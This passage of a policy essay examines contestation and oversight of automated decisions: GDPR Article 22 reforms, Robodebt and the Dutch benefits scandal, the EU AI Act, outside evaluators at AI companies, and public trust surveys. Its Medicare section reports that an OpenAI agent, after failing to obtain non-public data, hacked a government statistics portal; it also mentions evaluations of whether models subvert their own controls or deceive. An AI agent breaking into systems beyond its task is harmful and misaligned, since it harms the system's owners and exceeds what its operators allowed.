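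The drivers who lost income will receive none of the €824.99 million, because fines of this kind go to the state. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers request their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation, but Sterling did not report that a claim had been filed. Six years after the complaint, the drivers have an official finding that software made decisions about them unlawfully, but they still have no payment for the weeks they couldn't work.

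### Human review before or after the decision

Lawmakers have to choose whether a person must review a significant decision before it takes effect or only when somebody objects. The table compares the EU's prohibition with three newer rules.

| Rule | Decisions it covers | May software decide alone? | What the person can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Only for a contract, under a law or with explicit consent | Human intervention, a chance to give a view and contest |
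| UK rules, since 5 February 2026 | The same kind of decision | Generally yes, with safeguards, but rarely with sensitive data | Information, human intervention, a chance to give a view and contest |
| California's rules, from 1 January 2027 | Significant decisions in which technology replaces, or largely replaces, human judgement | Yes, after notice | An explanation and, in most cases, an opt-out or an appeal to a human |
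| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on most high-risk AI systems, even if a human decides | The article doesn't restrict this | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The UK has moved furthest from prohibiting automated decisions. It replaced its version of Article 22 with four articles, 22A to 22D, which let companies automate most decisions that significantly affect people if they provide safeguards. When a British company assesses whether a person was meaningfully involved in a decision, it must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about someone. This addresses the problem in the SCHUFA case, but reliance on profiling is only one factor in the assessment.

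A driver can keep earning while his case is reviewed if someone has to check the decision before his account is blocked. If someone checks only after he objects, he loses his income at once and has to get through all four steps to recover it.

A platform has good reason to suspend a suspected fraudster automatically until a person can look at the case, preferably within hours, because the fraud could otherwise continue for days while reviewers work through a queue. Low ratings are rarely an emergency, so the need for speed is a poor argument for deactivating someone permanently over them.

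California's rules allow automated decisions, but a business will generally have to let people opt out unless it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. This gives businesses a reason to set up a working appeal, because they can then keep automating the first decision. The rules have not yet taken effect, so nobody knows how good these appeals will be.

Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills the gap that the word "solely" creates. The plumber could ask for an explanation even though a loan officer had reviewed his file, because credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list also includes many systems for managing workers. But Article 86 would not entitle him to a new decision, so it takes him only as far as the second step. The EU has also postponed the main rules for high-risk systems.

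### The proposal to change the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 of the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, the same package that weakened the duty of AI literacy. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban on fully automated decisions. The proposal would instead list the conditions under which companies may make them.

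The most important change is to the exception for contracts. At present, if a company claims it needed to automate a decision, the fact that a human could have made it equally well can count against the company. Under the Commission's text, that fact would no longer be enough to defeat the claim. A bank could argue that it needs to use software to refuse loans even though its loan officers used to make those decisions.

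Turki reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed amendments to four past cases of workplace data abuse. They concluded that the amendments would have strengthened Uber's legal position against the drivers in Amsterdam, because Uber could have called automated fraud detection necessary for its contracts with them. This is a trade union institute's informed argument about how judges would rule, not an observed effect.

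Its other finding, which may matter more in practice, is that the Commission's amendments could let a company refuse a worker's request for data because the worker wanted it for an employment dispute and not for data protection. Drivers for Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, had used their right of access to get evidence for their claims. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered the companies to give them specified personal data and meaningful information about some of the companies' automated systems. Under the amendments, workers might fail at the second step, even if they had strong rights at the later ones.

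The member states' governments agreed their own position in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The main disputes were about cookie banners and the use of personal data to train AI. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the governments want to keep the existing definition of personal data. Keeping it would help people who want to contest a decision, because the right of access covers only data that meet that definition.

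The best evidence on Article 22 comes from earlier in the year. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the first compromise text from the Council of the European Union appeared to have removed the Commission's changes to the article. But the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) shows that its working group had received five compromise texts by June, and the June text amended fourteen articles of the GDPR. The first draft is therefore only a weak guide to what governments agreed in October.

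If the October position leaves Article 22 unchanged, the Commission's version could still return. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February, and the three institutions will then negotiate. The prohibition stays in force until they agree on a text and adopt it.

### Who can afford to complain?

Critics argue that individual rights burden the people least able to use them. A driver who has just lost his income has to find out about Article 22, write to a company in another country, judge whether its answer is complete and perhaps pay a lawyer. The company holds nearly all the evidence. Turki quotes Ponce Del Castillo's warning that workers whose employer monitors them illegally may have no way to prove it.

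In a survey by the Dutch regulator, reported by PPC Land, nearly two in five residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them. Those who do know are probably better educated on average, and may be better at arguing their case. If they win most of the reversals, the remaining errors will increasingly affect everyone else.

An individual challenge also usually corrects only one file. If the plumber produces his receipt, the bank restores his six points, but its model continues to underrate other self-employed applicants. The bank might even cite its complaints procedure as proof that the model is fair.

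Collective complaints address part of this criticism. The French drivers didn't each have to know data protection law, because the Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained for all of them. That complaint led to three fines and, according to the regulator, ended the practice for every driver. A single driver with a blocked account also can't tell whether a person reviewed his case, but 171 drivers who all lost their income without a hearing have good evidence of a pattern.

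People can contest a decision as a group only if somebody organises them. Drivers for one company can find each other online, at airports or through a union, but people a bank has refused don't know who the others are and may be too embarrassed to ask.

A group also depends on a regulator with the time and will to act. The Dutch authority imposed fines in only 0.03% of cases from 2018 to 2023, according to figures that PPC Land cites. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board warned that a growing number of complaints, some of them due to AI, was straining the authorities. Chatbots may make it easier for individuals to complain, but the added complaints may leave regulators less time for each one.

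Companies could take over much of the work in the first two steps. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend telling people which personal data a decision used. If the bank sent this with every refusal, the plumber could see "missed payments: 1" and look for the receipt, even if he knew nothing about Article 22. The letter still wouldn't show him that the model underrates self-employed people, but an auditor could find that out without waiting for a complaint.

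## Can institutions regulate algorithms already in use?

An auditor who finds that the bank's model underrates self-employed people still needs someone with the power to make the bank change it. Institutional oversight supplies that power through means such as prior approval, audits, courts and regulators. Most governments instead require a person to oversee the algorithm, and Ben Green, the best-known advocate of institutional oversight, came to the idea by studying that approach.

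### What 41 policies ask of people

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 documents from around the world: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents on risk scores used in American criminal justice and child protection. He sorted them by what they require of people.

| What the policy emphasises | Number | Green's objection |
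|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions made "solely" by software | 20 | A person already makes the final decision in most high-stakes public uses, and a token check is enough to escape the rule |
| Officials' discretion to overrule the algorithm | 14 | Officials often overrule it at the wrong times |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | None of the policies defines "meaningful", and the measures they suggest don't reliably help |

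Green first concludes that people can't do what these policies ask. He relies partly on experiments in which overseers miss a system's errors and overturn its correct results, and partly on evidence from practice. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, regularly overruled recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

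Policies that call for "meaningful" oversight suggest that it requires the authority to overrule the algorithm, an understanding of how it works, and attention to the other information in the case file. Judges already have that authority. But explanations tend to make people agree with an algorithm whether it is right or wrong, and people keep deferring to automated advice even after training and explicit instructions to check it.

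Green's second conclusion is that such policies lend legitimacy to faulty tools. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, provided that it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out a contradiction in this reasoning, since judges have no reason to look at a score that can't change any sentence, but a score that is supposed to improve sentencing has to change some. The judge's discretion did not resolve the court's doubts about the tool's accuracy and due process.

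Human oversight also provides someone to blame. After facial recognition software led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind the software and the police chief faulted the investigators. The chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the people who chose to buy and use the software more responsible than the investigators.

The first conclusion is somewhat too sweeping. Green cites a study in which child protection staff in Pennsylvania overruled many erroneous scores, and the Swedish mammography trial has since shown that radiologists and AI can work well together. But these exceptions support his remedy, because only testing could show that either arrangement worked. The second conclusion holds even if overseers are excellent. A reviewer who catches every false match makes police facial recognition more accurate, which makes it harder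 to argue that the police shouldn't have it at all.

### Evidence first, then approval

Green wants to move the burden of proof. At present, an agency may use an algorithm as long as a person oversees it. Under his proposal, an agency would have to pass through two stages before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report that justifies the algorithm. Some uses cross a "red line" and would be unacceptable however accurate the algorithm was, so the agency has to show that its own use isn't one of them. Green puts police facial recognition and predictive policing in this category. The agency then considers how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green says trustworthiness requires rigorous tests, openness about code and data, and a higher standard where errors do more harm.

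| | Decision needs little individual judgement | Decision needs much individual judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm mostly or entirely decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

Deciding whether a child is safe at home takes far more judgement than checking whether a family's income is below a benefit limit.

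If people are meant to work with the algorithm, the report also needs evidence that they can. Green suggests starting with cheap online experiments with lay people, then running laboratory tests with the officials who would use the system. He also suggests monitoring the system after launch, for example to see whether officials overrule it more often for one racial group.

The second stage is public approval. A 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires this for surveillance technology. A city department publishes a report on the proposed uses and effects, and the city council discusses it at an open meeting, then approves or rejects the plan. For state and federal agencies, Green would adapt the American "notice and comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, takes public comments and must justify the final version in light of them. Courts can review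 that justification. None of the 41 policies required public approval, or a test of people and algorithm together before launch.

Green designed both stages for algorithms that an agency has not yet adopted. A legislature could extend them to algorithms already in use by setting a deadline for each agency to justify its system or switch it off. That would be harder politically, because the agency has already spent the money and dismissed some of the staff who used to do the work.

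### Laux's institutionalised distrust

Johann Laux accepts much of Green's argument and asks how to organise the people who oversee algorithms. Some, like the plumber's loan officer, can change a decision before it takes effect, while others, such as auditors and appeal bodies, can only correct it afterwards. Either kind may lack the skill for the job or have reasons to do it badly.

He takes his answer from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies make trust possible by building distrust into their institutions. Citizens can risk trusting a government because elections, courts and divided powers protect them if it turns out badly. Laux condenses Sztompka's list to six principles for overseers. A welfare agency might apply them like this:

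| Principle | What the agency could do |
|---|---|
| Justification | Prove by tests that its reviewers catch errors |
| Periodic mandates | Replace its outside auditor after a fixed term |
| Collective decisions | Have three reviewers decide before it stops a family's benefit |
| Limited powers | Let a second, equally expert body check the auditor |
| Justiciability and accountability | Give families an appeal, and answer in court for failed oversight |
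| Transparency | Publish how its reviewers work and how they perform |

The principles can conflict. An auditor on a fixed-term contract has less reason to please the agency, but her successor has to learn the system from the beginning. Members of a group can correct each other's mistakes, but they can also persuade each other to make the same mistake.

Laux also sees a problem with Green's first stage. An agency can test whether overseers prevent deaths and injuries, because everybody agrees that these are bad. Testing whether they protect fairness requires agreement on what is fair, and a report full of figures may hide the lack of agreement. An agency could still use the figures to identify overseers who catch almost nothing under any view of fairness.

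### Cost, delay and capture

A small town can't run laboratory experiments on every piece of software it buys. Green proposes reserving the procedure for high-stakes decisions. Agencies that buy the same product could also share the tests, but each would still have to check how its own staff use it, because workload and local rules affect that.

Delay is a more serious objection. While an agency collects evidence on a good algorithm, people go on making the decisions without it, with their errors and prejudices. A controlled trial answers much of this objection. In Sweden's trial, half the women had their mammograms read with AI while researchers gathered the evidence, so radiologists could start using AI without adopting it everywhere. Trials are less help in an emergency, or when the harm takes years to appear.

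Oversight can also fail through capture, in which overseers come to serve those they oversee. Under Green's proposal, the agency writes the report on its own project, probably with data from the vendor, and auditors who want the next contract may go easy on both the agency and the vendor. Fixed terms and published data reduce this risk, but they help less when the public wants a harsh policy. A city council can approve an unjust system if most voters expect it to harm only other people. Two welfare scandals show how much harm an elected government can do with such a policy before anyone stops it.

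### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents childcare benefit in advance and checked some of them afterwards. From 2013 it used a model that gave applications a risk score, with Dutch nationality as one of the inputs, and officials examined those with high scores. A separate fraud team investigated whole childminding agencies. In either case, officials could reclaim the entire year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Many parents suddenly owed tens of thousands of euros.

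The correction went roughly as follows:

1. In 2014 the authority stopped the benefits of families who used an agency in Eindhoven. The parents and their lawyer objected, but officials often couldn't or wouldn't tell them what they had done wrong.
2. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the authority, wrote that it had acted wrongly and should compensate these parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice.
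3. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report on the treatment of 232 of the families, called it disproportionately harsh, and also recommended compensation. The Ombudsman can't issue binding orders.
4. Journalists and two members of parliament kept asking for documents, and by 2019 the affair was national news.
5. In October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, ruled that the authority could reclaim part of a benefit instead of all of it. It had upheld the all-or-nothing approach for years.
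6. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee of inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). The government resigned the following month.

The committee found violations of basic principles of the rule of law and blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts. Any of them could have acted sooner. The Council of State is the clearest example, because it abandoned its strict interpretation of the law in October 2019 even though the law had not changed.

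An audit of the model would have found an important problem, the use of nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority concluded in July 2020 was unlawful and discriminatory on the tax authority's part. But removing nationality would not have protected a family that was flagged for another reason and then lost a year's benefit over a signature. Most of the harm came from the repayment rule, and the model helped determine whom the rule affected.

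The case also raises a problem for Green's second stage, because Parliament might well have approved the risk model. It had demanded a tougher line after news reports in 2013 about organised benefit fraud. If evidence on error rates and the size of the repayments had been published beforehand, members would at least have known what they were voting for.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simpler algorithm, and its fault was visible in the arithmetic. The software took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, for a total of A$26,000. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the next 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns A$1,000 of income to every fortnight, including those on benefits. She now appears to have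 hidden A$13,000 and has to find old payslips to prove otherwise.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in its July 2023 report that lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that this kind of averaging did not comply with social security law. The government went ahead in 2015 without changing the law, and expanded the scheme in 2016. Recipients and front-line staff noticed incorrect debts almost immediately.

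In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that Australia's Robodebt scheme could not establish a debt by averaging a recipient's annual income. The department did not appeal, and it kept using the method. Rulings at that level applied to one person and were not published, so other recipients' lawyers didn't know about them. An appeal could have produced a public decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated in 2017, but its report focused on fairness and communication and did not settle whether the debts were lawful. The government then cited the report to defend the scheme.

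A court case ended the Robodebt scheme. Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court with support from Victoria Legal Aid. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone and conceded that Amato's debt was unlawful. It later agreed to a settlement worth about A$1.8 billion in refunds, cancelled debts and compensation. The Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

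| | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Who saw the fault | Parents, their lawyer, an internal legal adviser, the Ombudsman | Department lawyers, recipients, staff, a tribunal member |
| Who could have stopped it | Managers, ministers, parliament, the Council of State | Managers, ministers, the Federal Court |
| How long correction took | Five years from the Eindhoven case to the court's change of course | Nearly five years from the legal advice, three from the expansion |
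| What ended it | Press and parliamentary pressure, then a new reading of the law | A test case the government could not defend |

People in both countries noticed the problems, but their warnings went to managers who were free to ignore them, or to bodies that could only give advice or decide a single case. Green's first stage might have stopped Robodebt, because the department would have had to state its legal basis for averaging incomes in a public report. His approval stage alone might not have stopped it, because the cabinet had backed the scheme and was counting on the savings.

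Britain corrected its exam algorithm far faster. On 13 August 2020, pupils in England received A-level grades that the exam regulator, Ofqual, had calculated after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. About 39% of the grades were lower than teachers had proposed. By 17 August, Ofqual had withdrawn the calculated grades and accepted the teachers' grades instead. Every pupil had learned the result on the same morning, could compare it with what a teacher expected, and was about to lose or keep a university place. The teachers' grades were also ready to use as a replacement. People with a welfare debt get their letters one at a time, often assume the mistake is their own, and have no second calculation to compare with the first.

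### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act puts human oversight at the centre of its rules for high-risk systems, which include those used in credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
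- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, the Act generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately. Laux observes that a second person can guard against carelessness or corruption, but that a group needs at least three members to judge much better than one person.

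Giving overseers a stop button doesn't help them judge when to use it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for placing the duty on providers when automation bias also arises from the design and the setting in which people work. A loan officer with four minutes per file, for example, gains little from knowing what automation bias is. In-Mind notes that the Act also intends oversight to encourage people and organisations to adopt AI, and Green worries about this effect if the oversight doesn't work.

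The Act requires part of Green's first stage. Providers must have their systems assessed before selling them, though for most listed uses they may do the assessment themselves. Public bodies and lenders must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, and describe how people will oversee it. But nobody has to show by experiment that the overseers catch errors, and no elected body has to approve the result.

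### The high-risk rules move to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk duties for listed uses such as credit scoring were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027. They also postponed the duties for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The same amendments weakened the duty of AI literacy.

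The European Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Companies would have had to comply before they knew in detail what compliance involved, and several governments had not yet set up the authorities to supervise them. Digital rights groups replied that people scored by these systems would wait another 16 months for protection, and that the law might be postponed again, since it had already been postponed once under industry pressure.

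The Commission's reason is a good one for detailed documentation rules, because a company might spend heavily on building the wrong thing. It is weaker for human oversight, because a bank doesn't need a European standard to test whether its loan officers catch planted errors.

The delay also matters because the Act, as adopted in 2024, applies to high-risk systems already in use on the starting date only if their design later changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case. A bank that installs a credit model before the duties begin and leaves its design alone could therefore avoid them for as long as it uses the model. The plumber's refusal may come from such a model. Data protection law still covers the model, and the fine against Uber shows that a regulator can act on a system years after its launch.

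### Outside evaluators in AI companies

A government can order its own welfare agency to open its files, but the most powerful AI models belong to private companies, which may use them internally for months before anyone outside knows they exist. In the autumn of 2026, two of these companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, gave outside evaluators access.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company said it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators see that information instead and report their conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto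 what they publish. Anthropic can still require redactions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, but outside experts can't argue for a different interpretation of evidence they can't see.

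METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is a safeguard because readers know roughly what is missing. They still have to take METR's word for the rest, so they are trusting the evaluator instead of the company, as O'Neill would expect.

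OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. The assignments are narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors.
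- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

OpenAI's pilot is much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive, Sam Altman, offered, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's 12 September pledge.

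Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disputing what they had agreed to. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that outside researchers worry the limits on access could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding. The dispute is days old, and outsiders can't yet tell who is right.

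Apollo had insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, an evaluator who gets too little access must either stay silent or publish a report that makes the inspection look more thorough than it was. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine, and OpenAI's protocol covers conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. But a company that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluators back, and a periodic mandate of the kind Laux recommends cannot help if the company decides whether to have an evaluator at all.

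### The Medicare breach

While these arrangements were being negotiated, Australians learned that an OpenAI agent using an unreleased model had broken into a data portal of Medicare, their public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The dates below are in Australian time.

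| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An agent with the task of researching medical spending fails to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacks the Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public |
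| 11 September | Services Australia's security team finds the email in its daily check, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that, according to the company, the breach happened while it was training an internal model without the safeguards of its public products. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 23 September. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports his complaint about the delay.

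OpenAI took at most 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email to record the incident. It found the breach only when it searched billions of past training and test runs after a July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The other 29 days are harder to excuse. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on reports in the Guardian and elsewhere, OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A complete report is useful, but when a portal is still vulnerable, a short warning should come first.

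In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he also described new measures to prevent it from happening again.

The government also lost time by leaving a message about a breach of its own systems in a public inbox. According to the same blog post, Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. A duty to report shortens only the company's part of the delay, so the agency receiving the report must also act quickly.

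### What regulators can know without disclosure

Regulators can learn some things from outside by testing a model after its public release, collecting complaints, and listening to employees who come forward. The owner of a hacked website can study its own logs. But the logs may record only that something sent strange instructions to a server in the early morning, without revealing that the intruder was an AI agent, who was running it, what its task was, or whether it had tried the same thing elsewhere. The tabled documents give no sign that Services Australia had noticed anything before the email arrived.

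Without help from the company, regulators know least about unreleased models and near misses, where an agent tried something dangerous and failed. Embedded evaluators might see both. But OpenAI's evaluators arrived five months after the breach, and none of the published assignments is a general search for incidents.

Mandatory reporting would fill part of the gap, but a deadline helps little if the law leaves out the incidents that give early warning. Under the GDPR, companies normally have 72 hours to tell the authority about a breach of personal data. With the same deadline, counted from 12 August at the latest, Australia would have known by 15 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did. But even in Europe, the GDPR rule would not have applied to this breach if the agent really touched no personal data. California's 2025 law on advanced AI gives large developers 15 days to report "critical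 safety incidents", but defines these mainly by deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so an intrusion into a statistics portal would probably not qualify either.

A reporting duty also covers only what a company finds, so a company that doesn't search its training runs will have nothing to report. A regulator would therefore need the power to require monitoring, inspect the records and punish concealment, and staff who can interpret those records. Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Until such a law is in force, the government will depend on companies to decide what to look for and how soon to report it.

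## Does public trust in AI follow its trustworthiness?

Public trust in AI can follow its trustworthiness only if people hear about failures and safeguards. Australians polled in August 2026 on how far they trusted AI companies could not have known that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare portal in June. Most opinion surveys also measure something vaguer than people's judgement of failures or safeguards.

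### What the surveys ask

Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, questioned 5,119 American adults in February for *Americans and AI* (2026). It asked separately about the accuracy of chatbots, about companies and about the government. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers businesses in general. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports a 2025 survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which asked its members' citizens about governments' use of AI.

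| What people judge | Key words of the question | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots' output | "I don't trust them to give accurate information" | Pew Research Center: 2,502 US adults who don't use chatbots | A major reason for 45%, a minor one for 30% |
| Companies | Confidence in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly" | Pew Research Center: 5,119 US adults | 59% have little or none |
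| Businesses that use AI | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | Gallup: US adults | 27% trust them "a lot" or "some" |
| Government as regulator | Confidence in the US government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively" | Pew Research Center: 5,119 US adults | 67% have little or none |
| Government as user of AI | Confidence that agencies will achieve each of six outcomes | OECD: people in its member countries | 43% expect better-tailored services, 35% fair treatment |

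Pollsters also ask about the people who run AI companies. On 13 November YouGov asked Americans, "How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?" The question is about the leaders' character, which may have little to do with whether their chatbots give correct answers. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported that surveys in Europe and America had found even less trust in AI's makers than in the technology.

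The level of trust reported also depends on which answers are counted as trust. In the Pew survey, 8% of Americans had "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of confidence in companies, and another 25% had "some". A journalist could truthfully report that a third of Americans trust these companies, or that fewer than one in ten do. Low confidence in the government as a regulator is also ambiguous, because one person may expect weak rules and another clumsy ones.

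Some polls measure whether people like AI companies more than whether they trust them, and a person can dislike a company but still be willing to depend on its product. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the AI giants. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular.

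### Distrust and heavy use

About half of US adults (49%) now use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, when the question was slightly different. About a quarter use them every day. Half of Britons use AI every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*. Yet in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 Americans, 52% felt more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, and only 9% felt more excited than concerned.

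Part of this gap reflects differences between people who use AI and people who don't. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* found that 56% of non-users regarded AI as a risk to society, compared with 26% of weekly users. If 67% of Americans lack confidence in the government as a regulator and 49% use chatbots, at least 16% of adults must belong to both groups, and the true overlap is probably much larger. In The Next Web (2026), Jeffrey Gottfried, who worked on the Pew survey, said of Americans, "They may use it, but they're still highly skeptical of it".

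Convenience explains some of this. Of the Americans who use chatbots, 61% say chatbots make them more productive. A user who gave them up would lose time and do almost nothing to prevent the harms she fears, such as job losses. She can therefore think AI is bad for society and still use it without contradicting herself.

Other people have little choice about dealing with AI. Search engines put AI summaries above their results, and 60% of Americans say they read them. Employers may expect their staff to use AI, and people who apply for credit can't opt out of the bank's model.

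People may also limit their trust to tasks where little can go wrong. In a British survey about shopping, YouGov found that 66% trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place orders. But low stakes can't fully explain people's trust, because 42% of American chatbot users ask for medical advice and 20% for emotional support. Some of them may check the advice with a doctor, which would lower their risk.

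Finally, the poll questions are often about companies or society, while people's use of AI depends on the task. A woman may have no confidence in AI companies because she worries about layoffs or her personal data, and still trust a chatbot to repair a spreadsheet. Pollsters could find out how much each reason matters by asking users what they stood to lose in their most recent task, whether they had an alternative, and whether they checked the answer.

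### Trusting the authorities instead of the system

In *The Sanction of Authority* (2021), Knowles and Richards offered an explanation of public distrust before most people had used a chatbot. Trust researchers usually assume a user who gets to know one system. But members of the public often don't know they are dealing with AI, and they lack the expertise and time to assess every system that affects them. Knowles and Richards conclude that the public can only judge AI as a whole, which they call "AI-as-an-institution". They mean the rules for AI and the bodies that enforce them, not the companies that build it.

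People already trust medicine in this way. A patient rarely asks to see her doctor's degree. She sees a white coat in a hospital and assumes that somebody checks doctors' qualifications. Drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, Knowles and Richards argue that such trust needs three things:

- signs that people recognise, such as the white coat
- norms that the institution visibly upholds by punishing those who break them
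- people with the power and resources to enforce those norms.

Knowles and Richards thought that AI had too little of all three. They argue that the public distrusts AI because it sees no such assurances, and that not understanding how AI works contributes little to the distrust. They even suggest that explaining to the public how a model works could reduce trust, by implying that people have to check it themselves. In their view, the public needs to know that a skilled auditor can examine the model and has the authority to act on what she finds. They think people should still be able to challenge AI, and they expect the resulting lawsuits to help establish the norms.

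### How the theory fares

The claim that people can't assess individual systems is well supported. According to King's College London's *Use of AI in healthcare*, the British public guesses that 39% of GPs use AI in clinical decisions, but the true figure is 8%. People who don't know where AI is used can hardly judge how well it works there.

The evidence that trust in AI depends on trust in the authorities is mixed. The OECD found that people who trust their government, or who think it regulates new technologies appropriately, tend to be more optimistic about the government's use of AI. This fits Knowles and Richards's theory, but it also fits a simpler one, that some people are more trusting about everything.

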